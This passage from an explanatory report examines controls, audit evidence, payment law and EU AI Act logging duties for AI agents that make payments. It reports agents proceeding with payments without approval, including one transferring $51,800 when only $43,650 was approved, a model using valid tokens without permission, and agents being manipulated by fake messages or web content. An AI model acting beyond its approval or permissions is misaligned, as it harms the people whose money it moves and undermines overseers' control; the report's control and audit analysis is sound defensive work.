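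Guan and colleagues classified 190 wrong answers by financial agents. Of these, 76% had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two had errors of arithmetic or accounting identity, so recalculating totals would have caught few of them. A useful rule is to compare the payment with a reliable outside source. For changes to bank details, Uniqus Consultech recommends independent verification and a hold before the next payment run. That hold would have stopped the manufacturer's €48,200 payment, whichever models its agents used.

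Requiring a person to approve payments above a threshold probably provides a more independent check than using another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. Those figures don't measure how closely a person's errors match a model's, and an approver who reads only the agent's summary may inherit its mistakes. A threshold also leaves smaller payments to the agents. If it were €50,000, nobody would have looked at the €48,200 payment, and a fraudster could split a larger invoice in two. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to a supplier over a period, and a change of bank details should send even a small payment to a person. These rules don't address how carefully people review the payments they see.

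The maker and checker agents need separate logins, because otherwise there is no separation to test, but separate logins don't make the two agents less likely to make the same errors. The payment system also has to enforce the split, because agents do not reliably wait for approval. On nine of Rupawalla's tasks that required approval, agents went ahead with the action in 255 attempts, and in 41 of those they acted without approval or for the wrong amount. In one, Gemini read that a request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 had been approved.

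Several recent designs enforce this separation in software. In *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, the programming interface prevents authors from publishing their own drafts. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes releasing a two-approver payment only if both approvals carry the same digest, a code calculated from the exact transaction, so that nobody can change the account number between approvals. Agents that create other agents need a further limit, since a maker could otherwise create its own checker. *L3M* (2026) describes software in which an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a new agent should generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions, which would prevent a maker without permission to approve payments from creating an agent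 that has it.

These designs separate the agents, but one person may still control both. An administrator who can edit the prompts of both maker and checker can commit fraud without an accomplice. Doeren Mayhew's *COSO releases generative AI roadmap* lists separating AI configuration from approval authority among COSO's safeguards, which covers part of this problem. The company should also prevent any one person from changing both agents.

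For routine payments, the best combination is probably fixed rules that the agents can't alter, separate credentials, and a person to approve exceptions and large sums. A second model is useful as an extra filter, but a company should not count it as an independent approver without measuring how often it repeats the first model's mistakes.

### What evidence of separation should an auditor demand?

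An auditor should start by mapping the chain from the supplier's record to the bank. For each duty, the map should list the agent or person, the login, the tools it can use, the model version, and everyone who can change its instructions or permissions. If the maker and checker share a login, or one person or agent controls both, the duties are not separated, even if every system's access report shows no conflicts.

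The map only describes the design, so the auditor also needs to test whether the controls work. In a test copy of the system, the auditor can use the maker's login to try to approve the maker's own payment or edit a supplier's bank details. The system itself should block and record the attempt. The auditor should then select real payments and rebuild each chain of steps across all the systems involved, as Acciarri and Sullivan suggest, to check whether one agent or orchestrator was behind steps that should be separate. For changes to bank details, Uniqus Consultech lists the access matrix, change log, record of holds and releases, and alert history as evidence.

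Records should also show what the checker examined. A checker that read the original invoice and the supplier's confirmed details has checked more thoroughly than one that read only the maker's explanation. The auditor should also look at how often the checker rejects payments. If it has approved every payment for a year, the auditor should find out whether it can recognise a bad one.

Finally, the company should show how often maker and checker fail together. It can do this by giving the checker 100 bad invoices that the maker wrongly passed, mixed in with good ones. If each agent normally misses 5% of bad invoices, an independent checker would miss about five of the 100, while one whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the maker's would miss about 52. The bad invoices should come from the maker's real errors where possible. Han points out that a checker can be excellent at catching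 random errors and still miss the ones its maker tends to produce.

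## When does payment law treat an agent's payment as authorised?

The bank that carries out a payment is separate from the payer's agents, so it can stop a payment that both the maker and the checker have approved. It also has its own legal duties. When a customer denies authorising a payment, payment law determines whether the bank or the customer bears the loss. Legislators have therefore had to define authorisation and decide who must prove it.

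The main EU law is the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015, which member states apply through their own legislation. The UK kept its version after leaving the EU. The US has separate rules for consumers and businesses.

### Consent and proof in the EU

Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Consent can cover one payment or a series, and the payer and the bank agree on how the payer gives it. The payer can withdraw consent to a series, which makes any later payment in it unauthorised.

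These rules do not require the customer to approve each payment separately. Like US controls law, Article 64 leaves room for general authorisation. A customer could in principle consent to a series of payments that an agent will choose, as long as the bank has agreed to accept consent in that form.

Under Article 72, if the customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that a payment instrument, such as a card or a banking app, was used does not "necessarily" prove by itself that the payer authorised the payment. If the bank alleges fraud or gross negligence, it must produce supporting evidence.

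The rule suits agents well. A bank's records might show that an agent presented a valid token at 14:05, but the token would be the same whether the agent had followed its mandate or misread it.

A bank that cannot show authorisation must refund the money by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. Businesses may have less protection, because PSD2 lets a bank and a non-consumer customer agree that Article 72 will not apply. The manufacturer disputing its €48,200 payment may have agreed to this when it opened the account.

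### Why a standing instruction fits badly

Article 97 requires strong customer authentication when a payer accesses their payment account online or starts an electronic payment. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have and something they are. These elements must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not automatically get another. If an agent keeps a customer's password and device key on the same server, it can present both, but they are hardly independent because a thief who breaks into the server could take both.

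For online payments, Article 97 also requires dynamic linking. The payer sees the amount and the payee before approving, and the approval produces an authentication code valid only for that amount and payee. In one common design, the payer's phone calculates the code from the amount, the payee's account number and a secret key, and the bank repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the amount or the account number, the codes differ and the payment fails.

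Dynamic linking shows which payment details the payer approved, but not whether those details were correct. It would have protected the manufacturer if someone had substituted a new account after the approver authenticated a payment to the supplier's old one. It would not have helped if the supplier file had changed before the approver authenticated the payment, because the code would then be valid for the new account.

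A customer who gives an agent a standing instruction may consent to a payment before its amount and payee are known. Suppose that on Monday a customer tells an agent to buy a train ticket to Vienna as soon as one costs less than €120. At three o'clock on Thursday morning, the agent finds one for €89 from a reseller the customer has never heard of. An authentication code from Monday couldn't include the amount or payee, and getting one on Thursday would mean waking the customer. Monday's instruction can count as consent under Article 64, but Article 97 generally requires the customer to approve the particular payment.

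Under the technical standards that accompany PSD2, a bank may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, until they add up to €100 or there have been five in a row. It may also skip it for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for payees the customer has listed as trusted. An agent that reorders the same coffee every month might therefore need no new authentication. The customer must still consent to these payments. A bank that does not require strong authentication also takes on more risk, because the customer then bears no loss from an unauthorised payment except in cases of the customer's own fraud.

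### What the new EU regulation would change

The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which will apply directly in every member state. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to the voting record cited in Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted the text. Its economic committee approved the regulation on 1 December, and the final vote is listed for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

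Berryman (2026) argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* that a purchase the customer has asked an agent to make is not a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), so agent developers could not avoid strong authentication by treating it as one. An MIT is a payment that the seller triggers under an earlier agreement with the customer, such as a gym's monthly charge. The PSR defines the term, although PSD2 does not. When a customer tells an agent "buy me this", the payer has triggered the payment. Article 3(67) also requires a mandate from the payer to the payee, whereas an agent's mandate usually runs from the customer to the agent. Article 91(2) lifts the authentication requirement only for payments that occur "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

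The first argument is weaker for an agent with a broad instruction to keep the house supplied with printer ink, because the customer does not ask for each purchase. The second still applies, since the ink seller has no mandate. A recital in the accompanying directive also supports Berryman's reading. The recital, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026), divides payments into those initiated "by the payer or on his/her behalf" and those initiated by the payee. A payment made by an agent shopping for its user seems to belong in the first group.

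A customer could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself, with strong authentication if they set it up remotely and the payment provider is involved. That would work for an agent that always uses the same supermarket, but not for one that searches the whole market.

Relabelling the payment does not help either. 3-D Secure, the protocol merchants and card issuers use to authenticate online card payments, has an "Other payment" code that could be applied to an agent's purchase, but Berryman points out that the code records only what the requesting party says the payment is.

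Article 51 of the regulation may be more useful. It would let customers set a maximum for each transaction or period, separately for each payment method, and the bank could not change these limits on its own. A customer could therefore reserve one card for an agent and cap its spending at €100 a month. If the customer raised a limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit would take effect only after a delay, which is four hours by default. The delay is meant to stop fraudsters who talk people into raising their limits, but it would also give customers time to notice that an agent had raised one.

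The regulation's best-known protection, Article 59, may not cover payments made by agents. It generally requires a bank to refund a consumer whom a fraudster "manipulated" by posing as that bank. If a fake bank message deceives an agent into paying, the bank could argue that Article 59 does not apply because the fraudster manipulated software rather than a consumer. Courts might well reject that argument, but legislators could easily have settled the point in the text.

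### The UK's open questions

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain much the same rules on consent and proof as PSD2. Their *Introductory provisions* (2024) define an "agent" as a person who acts for a payment institution in providing payment services, so a customer's shopping software does not qualify. They define "authentication" as a procedure for verifying a user's identity or the valid use of a payment instrument, so it does not cover whether the user permitted a particular purchase.

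In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), HM Treasury asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. It also confirms that it plans to start revoking the statutory rules on strong customer authentication, so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can write rules based more on outcomes. An earlier review found that the existing standards reduced fraud but burdened customers.

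This could let the UK solve the timing problem before the EU does. But dynamic linking produces some of the best evidence of what a payer approved, and a looser rule would need to preserve that evidence in another form.

Demand for AI agents could grow quickly. The FCA's Mills Review examined how AI may change retail financial services. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI driven change* (2026), research for the FCA found that about a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they have set. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review also predicts that consumers will, over time, create personal agents to manage their finances instead of using tools from financial firms. Banks would then receive instructions from agents they had not built or chosen.

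The FCA followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for financial firms and technology companies. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs and what liabilities accepting them might create for the firm. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the AI.

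These are sensible questions, but each bank must mostly find its own answers. One bank could refuse all agent payments while another accepts them with a token and a spending limit. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate FCA guidance for consumers, which mentions both approving each transaction and letting an agent act within limits set in advance. The FCA therefore seems to consider general authorisation legitimate, although it has not settled what evidence a bank must keep to prove it. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA also plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

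### How US law treats someone with your card

For consumers, the US rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The Act puts the burden of proving authorisation on the bank.

However, if the consumer gave someone an access device, such as a card or a code, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer permitted. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even when a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

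It is unclear how this exception applies to an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. The agent could be treated as the consumer's tool, so that the consumer initiated the transfer. Or the company running the agent could be treated as having initiated it, using an access device that the consumer supplied. The consumer would probably lose the dispute on either reading. The result may be different if a criminal steals the agent's credentials and makes the transfer directly, because the consumer never gave the criminal access. But if the criminal manipulates the agent into making the transfer, the bank could still invoke the exception.

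Wire transfers between businesses usually come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Under section 4A-202, a payment order is authorised if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. An unauthorised order can still bind the customer if the customer and the bank agreed on a security procedure, the procedure is "commercially reasonable", and the bank proves that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith.

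Whether a bank's procedure is reasonable depends on the customer. A court considers the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. An agent can quickly change a customer's payment pattern, so a procedure that was reasonable for a company making 20 payments a week may be inadequate once its agent makes 2,000.

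If the manufacturer had made its disputed payment from a US business account, the bank might only need to show that the agent's order passed a reasonable procedure, not that anyone approved it. Section 4A-203 lets a customer shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came from neither a person the customer had entrusted with payments nor someone who got access through a source the customer controlled. That would be difficult to prove when the company's own agent sent the order.

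The manufacturer can protect itself in advance, because the bank must also prove that it complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting which orders it accepts. For example, the manufacturer and its bank could agree in writing that no payment will go to a new account within ten days of the account being added. The bank would then have to enforce that limit regardless of what the agent concluded about the supplier.

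### The wrong printer ink

Suppose a consumer allows an agent to spend up to £100 a month on household goods and asks it to buy ink for a particular printer. The agent spends £62 on cartridges for a different printer.

In the EU and the UK, the bank has a good defence if it and the customer agreed to a series of payments within that limit. Consent under payment law is consent to the payment, so a person who clicks on the wrong cartridges has still authorised the payment for them. The customer's case is much stronger if the agent entered stored card details and the bank never agreed to accept consent through an agent. The bank would then have to show that the customer consented in some other way, and the valid card number would not be enough to prove it.

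In the US, the customer would probably lose under Regulation E even without any agreement about agents, because they gave the agent access to the account. The bank could also argue that the customer benefited from the payment by receiving some ink.

The results diverge more if the agent exceeds its limit. Suppose it had already spent £78 that month, so that the ink brings the total to £140:

| Rules | Wrong ink, within the limit | Wrong ink, total of £140 |
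|---|---|---|
| EU and UK consumer rules | Probably authorised if the bank and customer agreed to a series within the limit | Unauthorised if the limit was part of the agreed consent; open to dispute if it existed only in the agent's settings |
| US Regulation E | Probably no refund, because the customer gave the agent access | Probably no refund until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers |
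| US Article 4A, if a business made the payment by wire | Binding if the order passed a reasonable security procedure | Binding on the same condition, unless the bank ignored a written limit that it had to follow |

Who pays can therefore depend on where a limit is stored. If a customer sets a £100 limit only in a chat with the agent, the bank can't enforce it. When the agent spends more, the bank could argue that the customer gave it unrestricted access to the card, and the customer could argue that they never consented to more than £100. Under PSD2, the customer's argument has some force, because the bank must show that the customer consented to the payment, not just that they gave the agent access. Under Regulation E, the bank may only need to show access.

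A customer whose claim against the bank fails may still have other remedies. In the EU and the UK, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days and return the goods, even if an agent chose them. US federal law has no equally general right. The customer could also claim against the company that supplied the agent, but the law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the consumer who deployed the agent, its developer or another party is liable. The contracts may not settle this, as Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) warns that the AI provider, wallet, bank and merchant may each describe themselves as a limited technical intermediary.

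Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that UK rules on authorised push payment fraud might show how regulators would divide the loss. In this fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending money. The sending and receiving payment firms generally each pay half of the refund, which is capped at £85,000.

The comparison works best when a criminal deceives an agent, because both firms have some chance to spot the fraud. It works poorly for the ink purchase, because the seller was honest and its bank had no reason to intervene. The agent's supplier was best placed to prevent the mistake, but it would pay nothing if the payment firms split the refund equally. Those firms may also deduct up to £100 from a claim, which is more than the entire £62 refund.

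### Consent in two stages

Pinsent Masons expects new UK rules on consent and authorisation for agents' payments, because existing authentication requirements were designed for payments that humans initiate. One option is to split consent into two stages. The customer first uses strong authentication to approve a mandate that sets a spending limit, a duration and the permitted types of purchase. When the agent later tries to pay, the bank or wallet checks the payment against those terms and, if it meets them, executes it without contacting the customer. A payment outside the terms fails or goes back to the customer for approval.

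The UK's variable recurring payments are a precedent for this idea. They let a customer set limits once and then allow later payments of different amounts. These payments normally go to a payee the customer has already chosen, whereas a shopping agent may choose a new one each time. A two-stage mandate would therefore have to specify acceptable payees by category or by list, and a fraudulent shop can easily put itself in the right category.

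The first objection is that such a mandate has uncertain effect under current law. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) concludes that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. The customer could still consent directly to a series of payments and use the agent to select them, so the law would not have to treat software as the customer's representative. However, the EU's authentication rules would still apply to individual payments unless an exemption covered them.

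Ashfords raises the harder problem of a payment that fits every recorded limit but that the customer never wanted. An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or choose a fraudulent seller because of manipulated web content. The question is then whether the agent acted within the "substance" of its authority. The second stage cannot settle this if the bank sees only an amount, a merchant and a date. In the printer case, the bank does not know which cartridges the customer needed.

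Supporters could reply that banks have never checked whether people buy the right ink. That seems a good reason not to hold the bank liable, since a bank that had to refund every disappointing purchase by an agent would probably refuse to deal with agents. But the customer shouldn't necessarily bear the whole loss, because the agent's supplier knows, or could know, that the customer asked for one model and received another.

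A workable rule would separate the customer's dispute with the bank from the dispute with the agent's supplier. The bank would have to prove that the customer approved the mandate and that the payment met every condition the bank had agreed to check. The supplier would have to explain any departure from the customer's instruction, even if the payment was within the limit. To support that explanation, Ashfords recommends keeping the instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, its steps and any warning signs. The bank would usually hold only part of this record. The bank and the customer would also both need to be able to verify the mandate, for example by checking a signature on it.

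### Which rules work outside payments?

Article 72's rule on recorded use is the easiest to extend beyond payments. A valid token in a log should not by itself prove that someone permitted an email, a database query or a form submission, because the tokens that Claude Mythos 5 used without permission were also valid. The article's burden of proof also suits other services where one company controls the login system and its records, although the consequences of failing to meet it will depend on the type of dispute.

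Under the PSR's impersonation rule, a bank that alleges gross negligence must first ask the consumer what happened, and it may not expect more information than a consumer in that position could reasonably have. This protection is useful in disputes about an agent's conduct, because a consumer who typed one sentence to an agent should not have to produce records of its tool calls.

Dynamic linking could protect other actions if the approval covered the right details. For an email, the code could cover the recipient, the text and the attached file, so changing any of them would cancel the approval. A person can read short details, such as an amount and a payee, in seconds. But a code tied to a 60-page contract would prove only which contract the person approved, and they may not have read it.

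Other services could also enforce limits on agents, as banks do with spending limits. A mail server could restrict an agent to known recipients and impose a delay before accepting new ones, like the PSR's four-hour delay. Section 4A-202 adds the useful principle that a service provider should have to honour restrictions its customer has given it in writing.

Regulation E's access-device exception would be a poor general rule. It may be tolerable for a relative with a bank card, whom the consumer knows and can ask about a purchase. But an agent often needs broad technical access to perform a narrow task, and treating that access as consent to everything it makes possible would make the mandate's limits meaningless. The exemptions for small payments don't transfer well to other kinds of actions either, because money is a poor measure of harm for many of them, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia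 police, which was free to submit.

Payment law can rely on refunds because a bank can usually restore a customer's balance. No similar remedy exists when an agent emails confidential information to someone, because the disclosure cannot be undone. For actions like that, the service should check authorisation before it carries out the agent's request.

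## Do the EU AI Act's logging duties prove that an action was authorised?

Agents also take many actions that payment law does not cover, such as sending emails, filling in forms and making decisions about people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI systems in general and requires the riskier ones to produce logs. A log that complies with the Act usually would not prove that someone had permitted the agent's action, because the logging duties are about how a system worked, and an auditor also needs to know who allowed it to act.

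The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a credit-scoring agent to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own agent is both.

### What the logs have to record

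Under Article 12, as published in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Notes that staff write up afterwards are not enough. The logs must serve three purposes:

- **Finding risks and major changes.** The log should help identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or undergo a "substantial modification". That term means a change the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
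- **Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform in use and to check that they still comply with the Act.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** Article 26(5) requires deployers to watch how the system operates and to inform the provider of risks.

These purposes reflect product safety law, which the Act largely follows. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that Article 12 sets these purposes but doesn't prescribe a log format or specific fields.

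Suppose a lender's agent reads applicants' bank statements, calculates a credit score and refuses anyone below 580. The lender's credit committee had approved a threshold of 560, but an employee later raised it. The agent then refuses an applicant who scored 571. A log that complies with Article 12 would help with the five questions about authorisation only in part:

| Question | What the lender's log would probably show |
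|---|---|
| Who gave the permission? | Nothing, unless the provider chose to record it |
| Was that person entitled to give it? | Nothing; the answer is in the lender's own rules on who may set credit policy |
| What did the permission cover? | The threshold of 580 that the agent applied, but not the 560 that the committee approved |
| Was it valid at the time of the action? | The time of the refusal, but not whether the committee's decision was still in force |
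| Did this action fall within it? | The score of 571 and the refusal, which an auditor could compare with the committee's minutes |

The log might not even show who raised the threshold. If the provider had planned for lenders to adjust that setting, the change would not be a substantial modification. The provider might still log the change to help the lender monitor the system, but Article 12 does not expressly require the log to name the employee who made it.

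### Instructions, oversight and storage

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. They would help an auditor who finds an unexplained code next to a refusal, but they can only explain what the log contains.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to covering approval. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

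"Authority" here means the power to supervise the system and intervene. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect, so a credit officer who could have stopped the agent's refusal did not necessarily approve it. The general rules also do not require the log to name the officer.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Financial institutions that must meet EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires. This could help the lender's auditor, who might find the agent's log and the credit committee's decision in the same archive.

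However, the duty to keep logs under Articles 19 and 26(6) covers only those that the system generates automatically. It does not cover the committee's minutes, the employee's job description or an email approving the new threshold, though the lender may have to keep these under other rules.

### The rule that requires names

The Act has a stricter logging rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 12(3), their logs must at least record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result.

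There are people to name because Article 14(5) bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two members of staff must each check the match before anyone turns the visitor away. The log must identify both of them, so an auditor would know whom to question and could check whether they had the required training and authority.

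Even this record does not fully prove authorisation. The two employees confirm that the visitor is the person on the list, but the log need not show who put the name there or whether the stadium was entitled to ban that person. Still, a similar rule for credit refusals would give the rejected applicant more than the general duties do, because the lender would have to name the people who had checked the result.

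### Which agents do the duties cover?

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by EU safety legislation, such as a medical device. The Act doesn't mention AI agents by name, so an agent's classification depends on what its provider intends it to do.

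The lender's agent is covered because systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons are high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but Help Net Security doubts that this would cover an agent that uses tools and acts independently on the results. The exemption is also unavailable to systems that profile people, as credit scoring normally does.

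The Act's logging duties usually do not cover the manufacturer's payables agent, because paying suppliers is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system cannot be high-risk under that annex if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. The duties would therefore not apply to the disputed €48,200 payment, and a larger amount would not change that. They could apply if the manufacturer also used the agent to evaluate employees' performance, which is a listed use.

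The logging duties would not apply to most of the other agents discussed so far either. An agent that buys printer ink has no high-risk purpose, and a consumer who uses it privately is not a deployer under the Act. Annex III also did not cover Claude Haiku 4.5's test task of filling in forms on random web pages, even though one of the forms belonged to the police.

The Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by the compliance company Enzai, cover "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions". If the linked agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would assess them as one system. So a lender could not avoid the logging duties by having one agent fetch bank statements, another calculate the score and a third send the refusal. This helps auditors, who need to follow a decision through the whole chain. According to Arthur Cox, human oversight does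 not take a system out of the high-risk category either.

But this guidance is about classification, so it determines which agents need logs and doesn't settle whether those logs must include permissions. The European Commission says in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements will follow, that the classification guidelines are not binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July, with the final version due by the end of the year.

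### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation. The lender therefore has no logging duty under these articles yet.

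It may not have one in December 2027 either. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes Article 111(2)'s grace period for existing systems. If a system is already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the high-risk rules generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Companies often replace the language model inside an agent, and a regulator could well treat that as a significant change. Relying on the grace period would be risky for a lender, since fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

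### What the draft standards add

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

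Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes the two draft standards on logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and provides the technical groundwork, while prEN 18229-1 is European and connects that work to the Act. In June the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had just gone out for public comment. A July data sheet from Luxembourg's government, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still lists both as under development. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), have agreed to skip the formal vote on the AI Act standards if the comment stage goes well, which could save some time before December 2027.

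CEN's *prEN 18229-1* contains the definition most relevant to authorisation. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system conformed to the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For the lender, this would mean showing that the agent was the assessed version and was scoring consumer credit, but not necessarily that the committee had approved a threshold of 580.

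The draft's examples of events are also technical, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. Its table of contents lists a separate clause on the people who review biometric matches, but none on people who approve the actions of other systems. One requirement could help with disputes, though, because the provider of a system that might cause irreversible harm must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

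CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* covers more of what an auditor of agents would want. It includes user requests, their outcomes and human interventions among the events that trigger logging, and the log can record decisions such as approving a transaction. Entries may also come from outside observers, so a bank or email service could contribute its own record. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrical engineering association, lists user IDs among the contents of a log "where privacy permits".

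If the lender's log included a user ID, it could show that a particular employee raised the threshold at 16:20 on a Tuesday. The auditor would still need the lender's rules to determine whether that employee was allowed to raise it. The draft also makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log. A careful provider might treat unauthorised changes to credit policy as a serious risk and record every approval, while another might log only the score and any software errors.

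### Spain's guide to records

A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) gives more practical advice. It is not binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus. Its list of common log contents includes the identity of the user or system that logged the event, the model version and settings, the input data and its source, and the output. It also includes "user authentication and authorization".

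The phrase probably refers to access rights rather than the missing record, because it appears under security and privacy information, next to encryption and attempts at unauthorised access. Access rights did not settle whether the action by the manufacturer's payables agent was authorised.

The guide's example of an AI system for staff promotions is more helpful. AESIA suggests recording who performed each action, what the company decided after each evaluation and why. If the lender did the same, its log would name the person behind the new threshold and give their reasons. The guide also suggests adding whatever a record needs to serve as evidence, which could include a reference to the committee's decision.

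AESIA is strict about permission in one case, the destruction of records, which companies must always authorise and document. A lender that followed only this part of the guide could prove who permitted the deletion of a log entry, but perhaps not who permitted the loan refusal that the entry recorded.

### Does traceability include permission?

Some developers think Article 12 requires more than it appears to. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a Commission-hosted forum by the maker of a log-verification tool, argues that an outsider must be able to check a record without trusting the company that produced it. The developer who wrote the Help Net Security article, who is also building a signing tool, accepts that Article 12 does not mention tamper-proofing but considers a log worthless as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed.

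Both are right that a log is more useful when outsiders can verify it. But their argument is about whether the log is reliable, and even a perfectly reliable log might not show whether the committee had approved the threshold of 580.

A better argument for including permissions rests on the Act's definition of "intended purpose", which covers the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's instructions and other documents. Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability appropriate to that purpose. Suppose the instructions for the credit agent say that only the credit committee may change the threshold. The committee's approval is then a condition of use, and a log that omits it can't show whether the lender was using the system as intended. The definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1 supports this argument, because it says the logs should let an authority verify that the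 system stayed within its intended purpose.

Whether an action is risky is a separate question from whether it was authorised, since an employee can set a fair threshold without permission and a committee can authorise a discriminatory one. It would therefore be less convincing for supporters to add that the log must capture an unauthorised action as a risk because it may endanger fundamental rights.

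The text better supports the narrower reading. Article 12(2) requires traceability of "the functioning" of the system, and none of its three purposes mentions permission. Article 12(3), the biometric rule, does require the names of the people involved. There would have been little need to add this for one type of system if every high-risk log already had to identify whoever approved an action. The biometric rule only sets a minimum for especially intrusive systems, so logs for other systems may also include names, but it does not make them compulsory.

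The narrower reading is therefore generally the better one, except where the provider has made approval a condition of use. In that case, an authority could reasonably expect the system to log the approval, or at least a reference to it. Article 26(1) also requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions for use. An auditor of a high-risk agent should read those instructions before the log, since they may be the only thing that brings the company's own approvals under the Act's duties.

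## How can permission be recorded so that an outsider can verify it?

The lender's credit agent could log the committee's approval even if the committee had not met. An outsider, such as an auditor, a bank or a court, therefore needs a record that the agent could not have produced alone.

Most proposals rely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and can share the matching public key with anyone. The private key produces a signature for a particular document, and the public key can be used to check that the private key signed exactly that text. If someone later changes one digit, the check fails. A valid signature shows which key signed the document, so its value as evidence depends on who controls the private key.

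There are two main designs. An authorisation server can record the permission and issue the agent a token, or the principal can sign a mandate that the agent presents to each party that needs to check it.

### A token from an authorisation server

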